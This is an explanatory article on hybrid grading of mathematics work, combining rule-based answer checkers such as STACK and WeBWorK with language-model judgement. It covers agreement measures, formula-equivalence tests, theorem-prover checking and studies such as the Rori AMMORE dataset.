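# Hybrid automated grading in mathematics: rule-based checks combined with language-model judgement

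## What is hybrid grading in mathematics?

Hybrid grading is a way of marking mathematics with two kinds of software. Fixed rules check whatever a computer can verify exactly, such as a number or a formula. A large language model (LLM), a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text, assesses written solutions, explanations, and sometimes the record of how a student reached an answer. The system combines the results into one mark, which a teacher may check before the student sees it. Hybrid grading is used for work ranging from school homework to university examinations.

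### Three kinds of work

An objective answer, such as a multiple-choice option, a number or a formula, can be marked by calculation or by comparison with a key. It suits a rule-based check, a fixed procedure that always gives the same verdict for the same answer. The procedure may match characters, compare numbers, or use computer algebra, software that can recognise two differently written formulas as equal. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automatic question writing and grading, treats the marking of closed questions as largely solved and concentrates on full-text answers. However, a rule-based check assesses only the final answer. Schaus and Ronval (2026) point out in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* that students often dislike multiple-choice tests because a small slip at the end of a long calculation loses them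 all the credit.

Open-ended work covers written solutions, explanations and proofs, which can be correct in many forms and can earn partial credit. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, write that a correct final answer may hide invalid reasoning and a wrong one may deserve substantial credit. Marking such work by rule would require a list of every acceptable wording in advance, which Vangelova and Gancheva (2026), in *AI-Based Automated Scoring Layer Using Large Language Models and Semantic Analysis*, call practically impossible. They add that early rule-based essay scorers were transparent and consistent but relied on surface features such as length and keywords. An LLM can match an unforeseen phrasing to a stated requirement, but it may grade the same answer differently a second time.

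Process-based work is work that a marker judges partly by how the student got to the answer. The marker relies on the attempt trace, the time-ordered record of a student's attempts, hints and messages on a problem. Suppose two students submit the same correct answer, one on the first try and the other after four guesses and a hint. Their written solutions may be identical too. Because the computer has logged every event, a rule can count the guesses exactly, but it takes judgement to tell whether a change between two attempts shows that the student understood a mistake or merely guessed again. Rules and the LLM therefore have to work on the same record, whereas in other kinds of work they can take separate parts of the task.

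### The older division of labour

Before LLMs, software graded objective answers and teachers graded everything else. ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform for middle and high schools, is one example. Its software tells students at once whether a multiple-choice, fill-in or numeric answer is right, while teachers score the "explain your reasoning" questions by hand, usually from 0 to 4 (Borchers, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling Learning from Judgment*). Teachers can also attach comments and look through every answer a student submitted to an open question, according to ASSISTments' guide for teachers, *Scoring and Leaving Feedback on Open Response Questions*. Teachers could therefore already see some of a student's process, but they did not have to grade it, and the platform did not hold them to a common standard for the 0 to 4 scale.

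Teachers' grading standards vary a good deal. Borchers and colleagues trained models to predict the scores that 99 teachers had given to 30,585 open responses. They measured how well each model separated higher-scored from lower-scored responses using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model given only each teacher's past grades reached 0.80, one given only the student's text reached 0.63, and one given both reached about 0.82. The teacher's grading history therefore predicted the score better than what the student wrote. Some of that gap probably comes from the fairly simple way the models represented the text. Even so, a system that agrees with teachers may partly be agreeing with their habits.

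In the same data, teachers also seem to have been marking work that did not need them. The researchers started with about 1.58 million records of open responses. After they dropped those without a skill label, those without any letters and those under ten words, 37,814 remained. The entries without letters were mostly numbers or symbols, which a rule might have checked. It is unclear how many there were, because an unknown share of the records were dropped for missing labels.

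Researchers have been working for some years on automating the teacher's part of the grading, which is scoring open responses. Erickson, Botelho and colleagues (2020) worked on this in *The Automated Grading of Student Open Responses in Mathematics*, before the current LLMs existed, and ASSISTments has since introduced automated scoring tools.

### Rubrics, points and purposes

A rubric is a scoring guide made up of criteria. Each criterion is a stated requirement that a piece of work meets or does not meet, usually with points attached. Evidence is a step, answer or event that counts for or against the work meeting a criterion.

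In an additive rubric, the student starts from zero and gains points for each criterion met. Schaus and Ronval describe an 8-point trigonometry question with five criteria, worth 2, 2, 1.5, 2 and 0.5 points. A student who forgets the negative square root in the second of two cases misses the fourth criterion and gets 2 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 6. Some of the instructors whose examination they used had mixed credits with penalties, and they rewrote everything as positive points that add up to the question's maximum, so that each point in the mark has a single source.

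Some rubrics use levels instead of additive points, which are easy to trace but can miss the overall quality of an argument. The grading system in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) gives each solution a single grade from 0 to 5 against general marking criteria. At secondary level, the rubric in *Human-in-the-Loop Benchmarking of Heterogeneous LLMs for Automated Competency Assessment* (2026) describes levels of competency and lists the questions that provide evidence for each.

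The purpose of a mark matters as much as how it is produced. Formative assessment supports learning in progress, as when a student practises and gets feedback. Summative assessment records what a student has achieved and counts towards a grade or an admission. The same problem can serve either purpose, and ASSISTments teachers use the platform for both. The consequences of an error differ, though. If the system marks a correct answer wrong (a false negative), a student who is practising may be irritated and have to try again. In the examination that Schaus and Ronval studied, which controls entry to civil engineering courses in French-speaking Belgium, the same error could deny a student a place. Unlimited retries, which *Focusing on Students, not Machines* lists among the attractions of automatic grading, would also change what an examination mark means.

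### Measuring agreement

Marks proposed by a machine can be judged on agreement and repeatability. Agreement is how closely the system's marks match those of human graders. Repeatability is how closely the system's marks match each other when it grades the same work again, and it can be high even when every mark is wrong.

*Advances in Auto-Grading with Large Language Models* (Fredrick Eneye, Ijezue and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 30 studies and found many measures in use. Accuracy and Cohen's kappa suit verdicts in categories, such as "met" or "not met".

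**Accuracy** is the share of cases in which the two verdicts match. If a teacher and a system judge ten solutions and give the same verdict on eight, accuracy is 0.8. When researchers compare points instead of verdicts, they often call this share exact agreement.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects accuracy for matches expected by chance. It is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the teacher finds a criterion met in eight solutions out of ten, a system that always answers "met" has an accuracy of 0.8. Its chance agreement is also 0.8, so its kappa is 0. A system that answers "met" eight times, but wrongly marks one solution as met and another as not met, has the same accuracy. Its chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

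*Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) uses kappa as its primary measure because it corrects for chance agreement. Fredrick Eneye and colleagues report that GradeOpt, an LLM grading system, reached an accuracy of 0.85 but a kappa of 0.73 on 1,218 answers that teachers had written to five mathematics questions. For ordered marks such as 0 to 4, a variant called quadratic weighted kappa gives large disagreements more weight than small ones, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

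The other three measures suit marks in points. The invented marks below, out of 10, are enough to show how they differ.

| | Teacher | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Student 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Student 3 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Correlation with teacher | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error | | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Intraclass correlation | | 0.67 | 0.50 |

**Correlation**, usually Pearson's r, measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. System A always marks exactly two points higher than the teacher, so its correlation is 1 even though it never gives the teacher's mark. *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability* likewise warns that a correlation of 1 between repeated measurements need not mean that the scores are interchangeable.

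**Mean absolute error** (MAE) is the average distance between the two marks, ignoring direction. For System B the distances are 2, 1 and 1, so the MAE is 4/3, or 1.33. Bias is the average difference with the signs kept. It is +2 for System A and 0 for System B, whose errors cancel out.

**Intraclass correlation** (ICC) is, roughly, the share of all the variation in marks that comes from differences between students. For System A, the variance between students is 4, the variance between the two markers is 2, and there is no residual variance, so the ICC is 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. This "absolute agreement" version counts a constant shift as an error, while the "consistency" version ignores it and would give System A a 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a consistency value above the absolute one suggests systematic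 bias. ICC can also handle more than two sets of marks, which makes it useful for measuring repeatability. Schaus and Ronval, for instance, had a model grade the same 435 geometry scripts four times.

A change in grading instructions can improve one measure while worsening another. Sapkota and Murshed had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended grade a discrete mathematics examination, first under a strict instruction and then under one more generous with partial credit. The more generous instruction cut the average error in the total mark from 12.66 points to 8.00, but it also lowered the correlation with the human totals from 0.58 to 0.34. Both correlations are rough because there were only about 28 students. Still, the choice of measure should depend on how the mark will be used. A fixed pass mark calls for a small error and little bias, while a competition for limited places depends more on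 ranking students correctly.

Human marks are an imperfect standard. Schaus and Ronval cite 1913 work by Starch and Elliott in which examiners gave widely different marks to the same mathematics script.

### An invented example

The following task and student are invented. The task asks for the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and carries 10 points:

- Part A (4 points): the entered answer.
- Part B (4 points): the written solution, with reasons.
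- Part C (2 points): "finds and corrects own errors".

In the attempt trace, the student enters "2", then "2 and −3", opens a hint, and then enters "2 and 3". The written solution correctly factorises the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 and gives both roots, 2 and 3, but does not explain why a zero product means that one of the factors is zero.

In Part A, the first entry is incomplete, the second contains a sign error, since putting −3 into the left-hand side gives 30, and the last is correct. The school must decide whether the earlier entries matter. In Part B, the missing reason is a real gap because the step relies on a property of ordinary numbers that does not hold in every number system. In arithmetic modulo 6, where 2 × 3 = 0, the same equation has four solutions. In Part C, the student corrected the sign only after opening a hint, and the criterion asks for finding the error as well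 as correcting it.

### From submission to final mark

Published systems divide the path differently. Vangelova and Gancheva count six stages in theirs, which they built around the learning platform Moodle. For the invented student, a hybrid system would work roughly like this:

1. The platform stores the entered answers, the written solution and the attempt trace.
2. A rule compares "2 and 3" with the key for Part A. If the rule cannot read an entry, it passes the entry on to the LLM or to a teacher.
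3. The LLM receives the task, the written solution and the criteria for Part B, and returns a verdict on each criterion with the evidence for it.
4. For Part C, rules pull the relevant events out of the trace, and the LLM judges whether they meet the criterion.
5. Ordinary code adds up the points. Schaus and Ronval keep this step away from the LLM, partly because LLMs can make mistakes in sums.
6. A teacher approves, revises or rejects the proposed mark, as in the workflow that Sapkota and Murshed recommend, and the platform returns the final mark to the student with feedback.

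## Which answers can rules mark on their own?

Rules can mark an answer on their own when the question writer can state in advance exactly what makes an answer right. A multiple-choice letter needs only one comparison, but a formula usually needs several, because students can write the same formula in many ways and a teacher may accept only some of them. Most of the examples below come from two free systems that universities use for online homework and tests. In STACK, students type mathematical expressions, and a computer algebra program called Maxima analyses them. In WeBWorK, each problem is a short program, written in a language called PG, that generates the question and checks the answer.

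### Exact match, normalised text and tolerance

The strictest check accepts an answer only if it is identical to the key. This works for the letter "C", but it rejects "1 + x^2" when the key is "1+x^2". Text normalisation removes such harmless differences before the comparison. mitxgrader's *FormulaGrader*, a formula checker for online courses, strips all spaces but treats m and M as different variables. According to STACK's *Answer tests*, a question author can also have the system convert an answer to lower case first, which would be a mistake if m and M stood for two different masses.

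Decimal answers need a tolerance. By default, the relative test in STACK's *Numerical answer tests* accepts a student's answer s for a key t if |s − t| ≤ 0.05 × |t|. The default tolerance is 2% in WebAssign's *Numerical Tolerance for Assignments* and 0.1% in WeBWorK. A student who enters 0.33 for 1/3 is off by 1%, so STACK and WebAssign would accept the answer by default and WeBWorK would reject it. When the key is 0, a relative tolerance is also 0, so STACK's relative test would reject 0.0001. Questions with a key of 0 need an absolute tolerance instead.

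### Are two formulas equal?

Suppose a teacher asks students to expand (x + 1)², and the key is x² + 2x + 1. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* lists seven ways to compare two expressions, such as a student's answer and this key, roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Student's answer | Identical to the key | Equal after reordering | Algebraically equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + 2x + 1 | yes | yes | yes |
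| 2x + x² + 1 | no | yes | yes |
| x² + x + x + 1 | no | no | yes |
| (x + 1)² | no | no | yes |
| x² + 1 | no | no | no |

A student who only copies the question can still give an answer that is algebraically equal to the key. *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy* (Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin, 2009) therefore distinguishes mathematically correct answers, which equal what the question asked for, from pedagogically correct ones, which show that the student has done the task.

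To test algebraic equality, STACK subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the difference and checks whether it is zero. For the third student, (x² + x + x + 1) − (x² + 2x + 1) simplifies to 0. For the last student, the difference is −2x.

STACK uses a different method for equations. It moves everything in each equation to one side and divides one result by the other. The equations 2x² − 10x + 12 = 0 and x² − 5x + 6 = 0 give a ratio of 2, a constant, so they have the same roots. For (x − 2)² = 0 and x = 2, the ratio is x − 2, so STACK treats them as different. Both have 2 as their only root, but it is a double root in the first equation.

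WeBWorK and mitxgrader check a student's formula by evaluating it and the correct formula at random values of the variables, then comparing the results within a tolerance. This works well for polynomials, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, and a random value is unlikely to hit one of them.

The tolerance makes the method more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Issue with tolerance on answer checking*, a thread on the WeBWorK forum, Seeburger described a problem that accepted 1000 when the key was 0.1(10000 + x). Another user, Paul Pearson, explained that WeBWorK by default tests five random points between −2 and 2. The key only varies from 999.8 to 1000.2 over that range, and 1000 is within 0.1% of all those values, so no five points in the range could have exposed the error. Seeburger fixed this by adding the test point x = 10000, where the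 key equals 2000.

Random points can also cause correct answers to fail. Boshuck reported in *comparing MathObjects Formulas (problem generating test points)* that WeBWorK had rejected the correct derivative of √(6x) because it could not find enough valid points. The derivative exists only for positive x, which is half of the default range. Problem writers can prevent this by choosing the range or the exact points. WeBWorK's *Formula Test Points* uses the example of √(x² − 4), which has no real value between −2 and 2, and lists −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 as its test points.

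### Tests of form and units

An equality test accepts any equivalent expression, so a question that asks for a particular form needs another test. STACK's *Algebraic Form* covers factorised expressions, single fractions, partial fractions, expanded expressions and completed squares. If the task is to factorise x² − 5x + 6, the factorisation test accepts (x − 2)(x − 3) and rejects the original expression. Because the test works over the rational numbers, it treats x² − 2 as fully factorised, so a teacher who wants (x − √2)(x + √2) has to check for that separately.

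Some of these tests check only the form of an answer. The lowest-terms test rejects 2/4 but would accept 1/3 when the correct answer is 1/2, so the question author has to combine it with an equality test. If a question asks for two decimal places, 12.30 is right and 12.3 is not, but Maxima drops trailing zeros, so STACK has to examine the characters that the student typed.

STACK's *Scientific Units* offers two ways to mark units. If the correct answer is 12.1 km and a student enters 12100 m, one group of tests converts both to base units and compares them. A stricter group accepts only kilometres, though it records for the teacher that the conversion would have worked. STACK treats an answer with no unit as invalid and does not mark it, so the student can correct it without a penalty.

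### Marking Part A by substitution

Part A of the invented task needs no answer key, because the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 is itself a test. A rule can put each entry back into the left-hand side and then count the entries:

- "2" gives 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, so it is a root, but the equation has two.
- "2 and −3" fails, because −3 gives 9 + 15 + 6 = 30.
- "2 and 3" passes, because 3 gives 9 − 15 + 6 = 0 and there are two entries.

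STACK's documentation recommends the same two checks, that every entry satisfies the equation and that the number of entries is right. Repeated entries can pass both, since a student who enters "2 and 2" has given two entries that satisfy the equation. If the answer is a set and simplification is on, Maxima merges the duplicates and the count falls to one. If the teacher wants a repeated root entered twice, the question's author has to turn simplification off.

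The final entry therefore earns all 4 points, unless the school wants the earlier entries to count.

### How STACK turns tests into marks

STACK combines its tests in a potential response tree. According to STACK's *Potential response trees*, each node compares two expressions with one test, which returns true or false. Each result has its own branch, which can change the score, show feedback to the student and record a note for the teacher. The branch then either leads to another node or stops.

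The tree uses only the student's current answers. STACK handles repeated attempts with a separate penalty, 0.1 of the marks by default. If the tree gives the invented student nothing for the first two entries, the third is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 of the marks, or 3.2 points out of 4. STACK keeps the best result after penalties, so another try cannot lower a mark, and a teacher can turn penalties off for a whole quiz. The developers recommend penalties for practice because they encourage students to read the feedback and try again. For an examination without feedback, they prefer partial credit.

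Trees also let a question author respond to likely mistakes. In an exercise from STACK's *Authoring quick start 3*, students integrate 3(x − 1)⁻⁴, and the correct answer is −(x − 1)⁻³ + c. A plain equality test would reject an answer ending in a capital C, so STACK has a test for integrals that accepts any letter for the constant. The same test gives a specific message if the student leaves out the constant or differentiates by mistake. A second node can then check whether the answer is factorised and comment on it without changing the score.

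**Follow-through credit** is credit for a step that is correct given an earlier wrong answer. STACK's *Authoring quick start 7* shows how to program it for a question about the tangent to x³ − 2x² + x at x = 2. Students first enter the derivative, which should be 3x² − 4x + 1, then its value at 2, which should be 5, and finally the tangent line, y = 5x − 8. Suppose a student forgets the last term and enters 3x² − 4x, then enters 4 for the second part:

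1. The first node substitutes x = 2 into the student's own derivative and gets 4. This matches the second answer, so the student has done the substitution correctly.
2. The next node compares the student's derivative with the key and finds that it is wrong. The author decides how many marks this case earns, and the feedback sends the student back to the first part.

A student who enters the same wrong derivative but then gives 5 gets no marks for the second part, because 5 does not follow from that derivative. This is harsh if the student had the right derivative on paper and mistyped it. The tree also needs every intermediate result in its own answer box. If the question had asked only for the tangent line, the wrong derivative would have led to y = 4x − 6, and a simple comparison with the key would have marked it wrong.

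### How WeBWorK uses randomised problems

In WeBWorK, the PG program chooses random numbers for each version of a problem, so students can work on the same kind of question with different answers. The checks have to change with the numbers. In an example from WeBWorK's *Setting the Domain for Answer Checking*, the program picks a whole number a from 2 to 5 and makes √(x − a) the correct answer. It then tests students' answers at points between a + 1 and a + 4, where the square root always exists.

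Question writers can attach messages to particular wrong answers. WeBWorK's *Answer Hints* uses the function f(t) = 2t and asks for f(3u), which is 6u. A student who enters 6t gets a message asking whether that is the right variable. Rules can also give partial credit for known errors. *Enabling partial WeBWorK answer scoring*, a help page from the homework vendor Edfinity, has code for grading the derivative of a power of x plus a constant. For x³ + 2, whose derivative is 3x², the code would give half credit for x², where the student forgot to bring down the power, and for 3x² + 2, where the student kept the constant. It would give quarter credit for x² + 2, which has both errors.

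WeBWorK can also check several answer boxes together, so authors can make one answer depend on another. In the forum thread *Creating exercises with answers dependent on previous answers*, Bruce Yoshiwara asked how to do this, and Pearson replied with code for a question about points on y = x². The code accepts the points in either order and gives half credit if only one is right.

This depends on the question's author predicting the errors. Nakamura, Higuchi and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic classification of incorrect answers to differentiation questions using Potential Response Tree*, note that the likely wrong answers depend on which functions a question combines, and propose an algorithm for sorting them. STACK's developers suggest reviewing students' answers after a year and adding feedback for the mistakes that came up.

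### Why no procedure settles every case

In principle, a program can always decide whether two polynomials are equal by expanding both, collecting like terms and comparing the results. No such method exists for wider classes of formula. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved this for formulas built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. No algorithm can decide, for every such formula, whether it equals zero everywhere. His proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero only when x is a whole number, so formulas with sines can encode the question of whether an equation has whole-number solutions. No algorithm can answer that question for every equation.

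School and university exercises rarely come near this limit, but ordinary software fails well before it. STACK's standard test cannot establish that ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) equals 2, an example that goes back to Cardano in the sixteenth century. Even polynomials can take too long to check. Expanding (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰ would show that it equals (a − x)⁶⁰⁰⁰, but this is far too slow for marking, so STACK tries to factorise the difference instead. Factorising can also run out of time when exponents are large, and the question author can turn it off, which weakens the test.

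Systems deal with this by checking answers numerically. For cases like Cardano's, STACK's developers advise adding a numerical test, and a calculator gives 2.000 for the expression above. LON-CAPA, another online homework system, lets the question writer choose for each question whether to compare answers using symbolic algebra or at sample points.

If the difference between two formulas simplifies to zero, they are equal, but if the simplifier gets stuck, the result is inconclusive. If the formulas clearly differ at a valid test point, they are not equal, but agreement at five points is only strong evidence that they are. A system could therefore accept an answer when the difference simplifies to zero, reject it when the formulas clearly differ at a valid test point, and set the rest aside. Bradford and colleagues thought there was probably considerable scope for combining the two approaches.

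### Checking proof steps with a theorem prover

STACK can check some written working line by line. STACK's *Equivalence assessment* describes tests of whether all the lines a student enters are equivalent, as x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 are. These tests do not check the size of each step or whether the order makes sense, and they would not detect that the invented student gave no reason in Part B.

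A theorem prover checks reasoning itself. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. The difficulty for teaching is that students have to write in the prover's own strict language. Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *LeanTutor*, let students write in ordinary English and use an LLM as a translator for the theorem prover Lean. The system takes one step at a time:

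1. The LLM turns the student's step into a command in Lean. Its instructions include a model solution, descriptions of the available theorems and commands, and five sample translations.
2. Lean runs the command after the steps it has already accepted.
3. If Lean reports only that parts of the proof remain unfinished, the system treats the step as correct and moves on.
4. If Lean reports any other error, the system marks the step as wrong and stops.

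For unfinished or incorrect proofs, the LLM then proposes possible next steps, Lean tests them, and the LLM writes a hint from the result.

The researchers tested the system on PeanoBench, a set of 371 proofs of basic facts about whole numbers, such as a + b = b + a. They wrote the English versions themselves and made the 146 incorrect proofs by deleting one of the last three steps from correct ones. Another 75 proofs were model solutions used only as reference material, which left 150 correct proofs to test. The table gives the share of proofs that the LLM translated faithfully. An incorrect proof counts as faithfully translated if the LLM translated every step before the error correctly and Lean rejected the faulty step.

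| Method | Single steps (900) | Correct proofs (150) | Incorrect proofs (146) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no model solution | 32.9% | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| Step by step, with model solution | 56.8% | 18.0% | 30.1% |
| Whole proof at once, with model solution | 51.8% | 26.7% | 21.9% |

The second column is much lower than the first because the correct proofs average six steps, and a single bad translation spoils a whole proof. The LLM was GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. Patel and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models could do.

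How the translations went wrong matters more for grading. In 51% of the steps the LLM got wrong, it had copied a command from the model solution. Lean's check is exact, but it applies only to the translation, so if the LLM did the same with a student's mistake, Lean could approve a correct step that the student never wrote. Lean can also reject a sound step that the LLM has translated badly, and the system then blames the student. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, although their spot checks suggested that it was not a big issue.

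The researchers also compared LeanTutor's feedback with feedback from the same LLM without Lean. Two graduate students rated the feedback on 21 incorrect proofs from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written it. LeanTutor's hints scored 3.7 for accuracy, against 3.1 for the LLM alone, and its suggested next steps scored 3.7 against 2.8. Both scored 3.4 for identifying the student's error, which matters most for grading. All 21 proofs came from the 44 incorrect ones that the LLM had already translated successfully, so the ratings exclude failed translations.

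### What rules miss

Rules sometimes reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In *WeBWorK debugging*, an online discussion, a problem author gives the example of the slope of the circle x² + y² = 1. The expected answer is −x/y, but xy/(x² − 1) is also correct because x² − 1 = −y² on the circle. If WeBWorK chooses x and y independently, its test points are usually off the circle, where the two formulas differ. The author's remedy was to test only points of the form (cos t, sin t), which lie on the circle.

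An unexpected method is harder to allow for. Seeburger's *Contingent grading* describes a question on the differential equation 2yy′ + 3 = y² + 3x, with a series of answer boxes that expected the standard substitution u = y². A student instead chose u = y² + 3x, which gives a simpler equation, u′ = u, than the standard method does, but the student's work did not match the expected answers. Seeburger asked how to give credit for both methods. The next section covers how often rule-based markers reject correct answers in real use.

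Rules also accept right answers that students reached by wrong reasoning. A student who "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which equals the key and is in lowest terms, so it passes every check described above.

The third gap is partly correct work. Bradford and colleagues compare a teacher's marks with computer algebra verdicts for the derivative of sin² 2x, which is 4 sin 2x cos 2x. When a student forgets one factor of 2 and writes 2 sin 2x cos 2x, the teacher gives 0.7 out of 1, while the algebra system returns only "false". A question author can add a rule for that mistake, but only if they anticipate it.

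Even a rule that awards partial credit checks only the properties its author listed. The documentation for STACK has an example that asks for a cubic polynomial p with p(0) = 1 and zeros at 2 and 3. A student who answers x² − 5x + 6 gets 2 points out of 3, because the zeros are right but p(0) is 6 instead of 1. None of the points depends on the answer being a cubic, so the quadratic (x² − 5x + 6)/6 would get full marks.

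## When should an answer pass from the rules to a language model?

An answer that a rule accepts is nearly always right, but one that it rejects may be wrong or may just be in a form the rule cannot parse. If the invented student had typed "its 2 or 3" in Part A instead of "2 and 3", a strict rule would have rejected the entry, although most teachers would accept it. An LLM can recognise such answers as correct, but it can also accept wrong ones or change what the student wrote. There are four main ways to divide the grading between rules and an LLM.

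| Design | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Split by question type | The question decides in advance whether a rule or the LLM marks the answer | Students do not always answer in the expected form |
| Rules first | The LLM marks only what the rules did not accept | The LLM accepts wrong answers, and nothing rechecks what the rules accepted |
| LLM reads, rules check | The LLM turns the answer into a form that a rule can test | The LLM alters the answer |
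| Both mark | A person looks at the disagreements | Both make the same mistake |

### Splitting by question type

In *General365* (2026), a set of 365 reasoning problems for testing AI models, a program called Math-Verify compares numerical answers with the key, and the LLM GPT-4.1 marks the 46 choice questions and 81 text answers. It is easy to explain which grader marks an answer because the choice depends only on the question.

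Students, however, do not always answer in the expected form. Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, asked students for the missing number in 1/5 × 2/3 = _/15. One replied "is 2", another "2/15", and a third "Hold am solving it". A rule that expects only a number would fail on all three, though the first two students had multiplied correctly. A fixed split can also give the LLM work that a rule does better, such as comparing a multiple-choice letter with the answer key.

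### Rules first

In a rules-first system, an answer passes to the language model only if the rules fail to match it to the key. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses this design to mark mathematics answers written by AI models. A program extracts the final answer, strips out spaces, commas and dollar signs, and compares the result with the key. If they match, marking stops. Otherwise GPT-5.2 extracts the answer again and judges whether it is equivalent to the key. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses the language model more narrowly in mathematics, marking only problems whose key is a free-form description that no matching program could verify.

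The argument for using rules first rests on **precision**, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and **recall**, the share of correct answers that are accepted. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on AI-written answers to mathematics problems. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged only 86%, so the checkers rejected about one correct answer in seven. When a small LLM re-marked the rejected answers, recall rose by about three percentage points and precision stayed above 98%.

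The LLMs were much less accurate on the answers the rules had rejected. A small one, with 7 billion parameters, had a precision of 79% and a recall of 59% on them, so about a fifth of the answers it accepted were wrong and it missed about two-fifths of the correct ones. These errors lowered overall precision only slightly because the rules had already accepted most of the correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training AI models and similarly found that rules mostly fail by rejecting correct answers, while LLMs lean towards accepting wrong ones. On one set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. However, another model showed the opposite pattern, accepting only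 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

Rules can also accept wrong answers. One checker in the review accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more. In a rules-first system, such an answer would get credit without reaching the LLM, and no later step would catch the error. The rules should therefore be strict, even if that means extra LLM calls.

### Rori and the AMMORE dataset

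The evidence above comes from answers written by AI models. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Love LLMs for Answer Interpretation*, tested the same idea on real students using Rori, a free tutor run by Rising Academies, an education network based in Ghana. Each lesson has ten practice questions of equal difficulty, which students answer on a phone keyboard. After a wrong answer they get a hint and a second try, and if that is also wrong they get a worked solution.

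The AMMORE dataset contains about 53,000 answers from 2,508 students, collected between January and April 2024. Rori's existing software, a mix of text processing and language classifiers, had labelled each answer "correct", "wrong" or "other". Two mathematics educators then reviewed the answers labelled "wrong" or "other" and found that 1,186 were correct.

For their first experiment, the researchers removed duplicates and easy cases, such as answers identical to the key. This left 4,463 hard answers, of which 1,528 were correct. They compared six ways of marking them. String matching accepts only an exact copy of the key, while text processing also standardises number formats and spacing before comparing. Three prompting methods gave GPT-4 the question, the key and the student's answer. Zero-shot prompting added only instructions, few-shot prompting also included three examples, and chain-of-thought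 prompting required GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving a verdict. In the sixth method, a rules-first system, GPT-4 marked only the answers that string matching and text processing had not accepted.

| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Precision for correct answers | Recall for correct answers | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.39 | not reported |
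| Text processing | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.006 s |
| LLM, zero-shot | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.68 s |
| LLM, few-shot | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.73 s |
| LLM, chain-of-thought | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2.79 s |
| Rules first, then zero-shot LLM | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | not reported |

Most of the improvement came from better rules. Text processing raised accuracy by 17 points over string matching, and chain-of-thought prompting added only one more. The rules-first system recognised the most correct answers, even though its LLM used the simpler zero-shot prompt and, on its own, did worse than text processing.

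Chain-of-thought prompting was also more than 400 times slower than text processing, and took over 16 seconds on its slowest answer. A rules-first system would avoid much of that delay, because Rori's software had accepted roughly 63% of all the answers in AMMORE and the LLM would not have had to mark those.

Henkel and colleagues also ran two of the prompts ten times each on 100 answers. Agreement between runs, measured with Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts), was 0.90 for zero-shot prompting and 0.88 for chain-of-thought. Agreement with the human labels varied more for chain-of-thought (0.66 to 0.86) than for zero-shot (0.62 to 0.70). A student who writes an answer in the same unusual way twice could therefore get different verdicts.

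### When the LLM overruled the key

One question in AMMORE asked for the value of the 7 in 4,170,348. The options included C (700,000) and D (70,000). The key was D, and a student typed "d". GPT-4 put the 7 in the hundred-thousands place instead of the ten-thousands place, concluded that the answer was C, and marked the student wrong. The prompt included the key, but the model solved the problem itself and graded against its own answer.

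A rule that ignores capitals would have accepted "d", so a rules-first system would have avoided this error. Another safeguard would be to ask the LLM only whether the student's answer matches the key, not to solve the problem.

In another case, the question was 3² + 3¹ and a student wrote "=6+6 =12". The human reviewers accepted the answer because 12 is right. GPT-4 rejected it because 3² + 3¹ is 9 + 3, so 6 + 6 is not valid working. The paper counts this as an error by the model, but a teacher marking the working might also reject the answer. If only the final answer should count, that needs to be in the instructions.

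### Newer models on the same task

These results are for a 2024 model. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a newer LLM grader on the same task of comparing a short answer with a key, using 473 cases constructed from science and mathematics questions. The cases included different notation, stray punctuation and whole numbers that were off by one. The grader made three errors, each time accepting an empty answer. A one-line rule can reject empty answers before the LLM is called.

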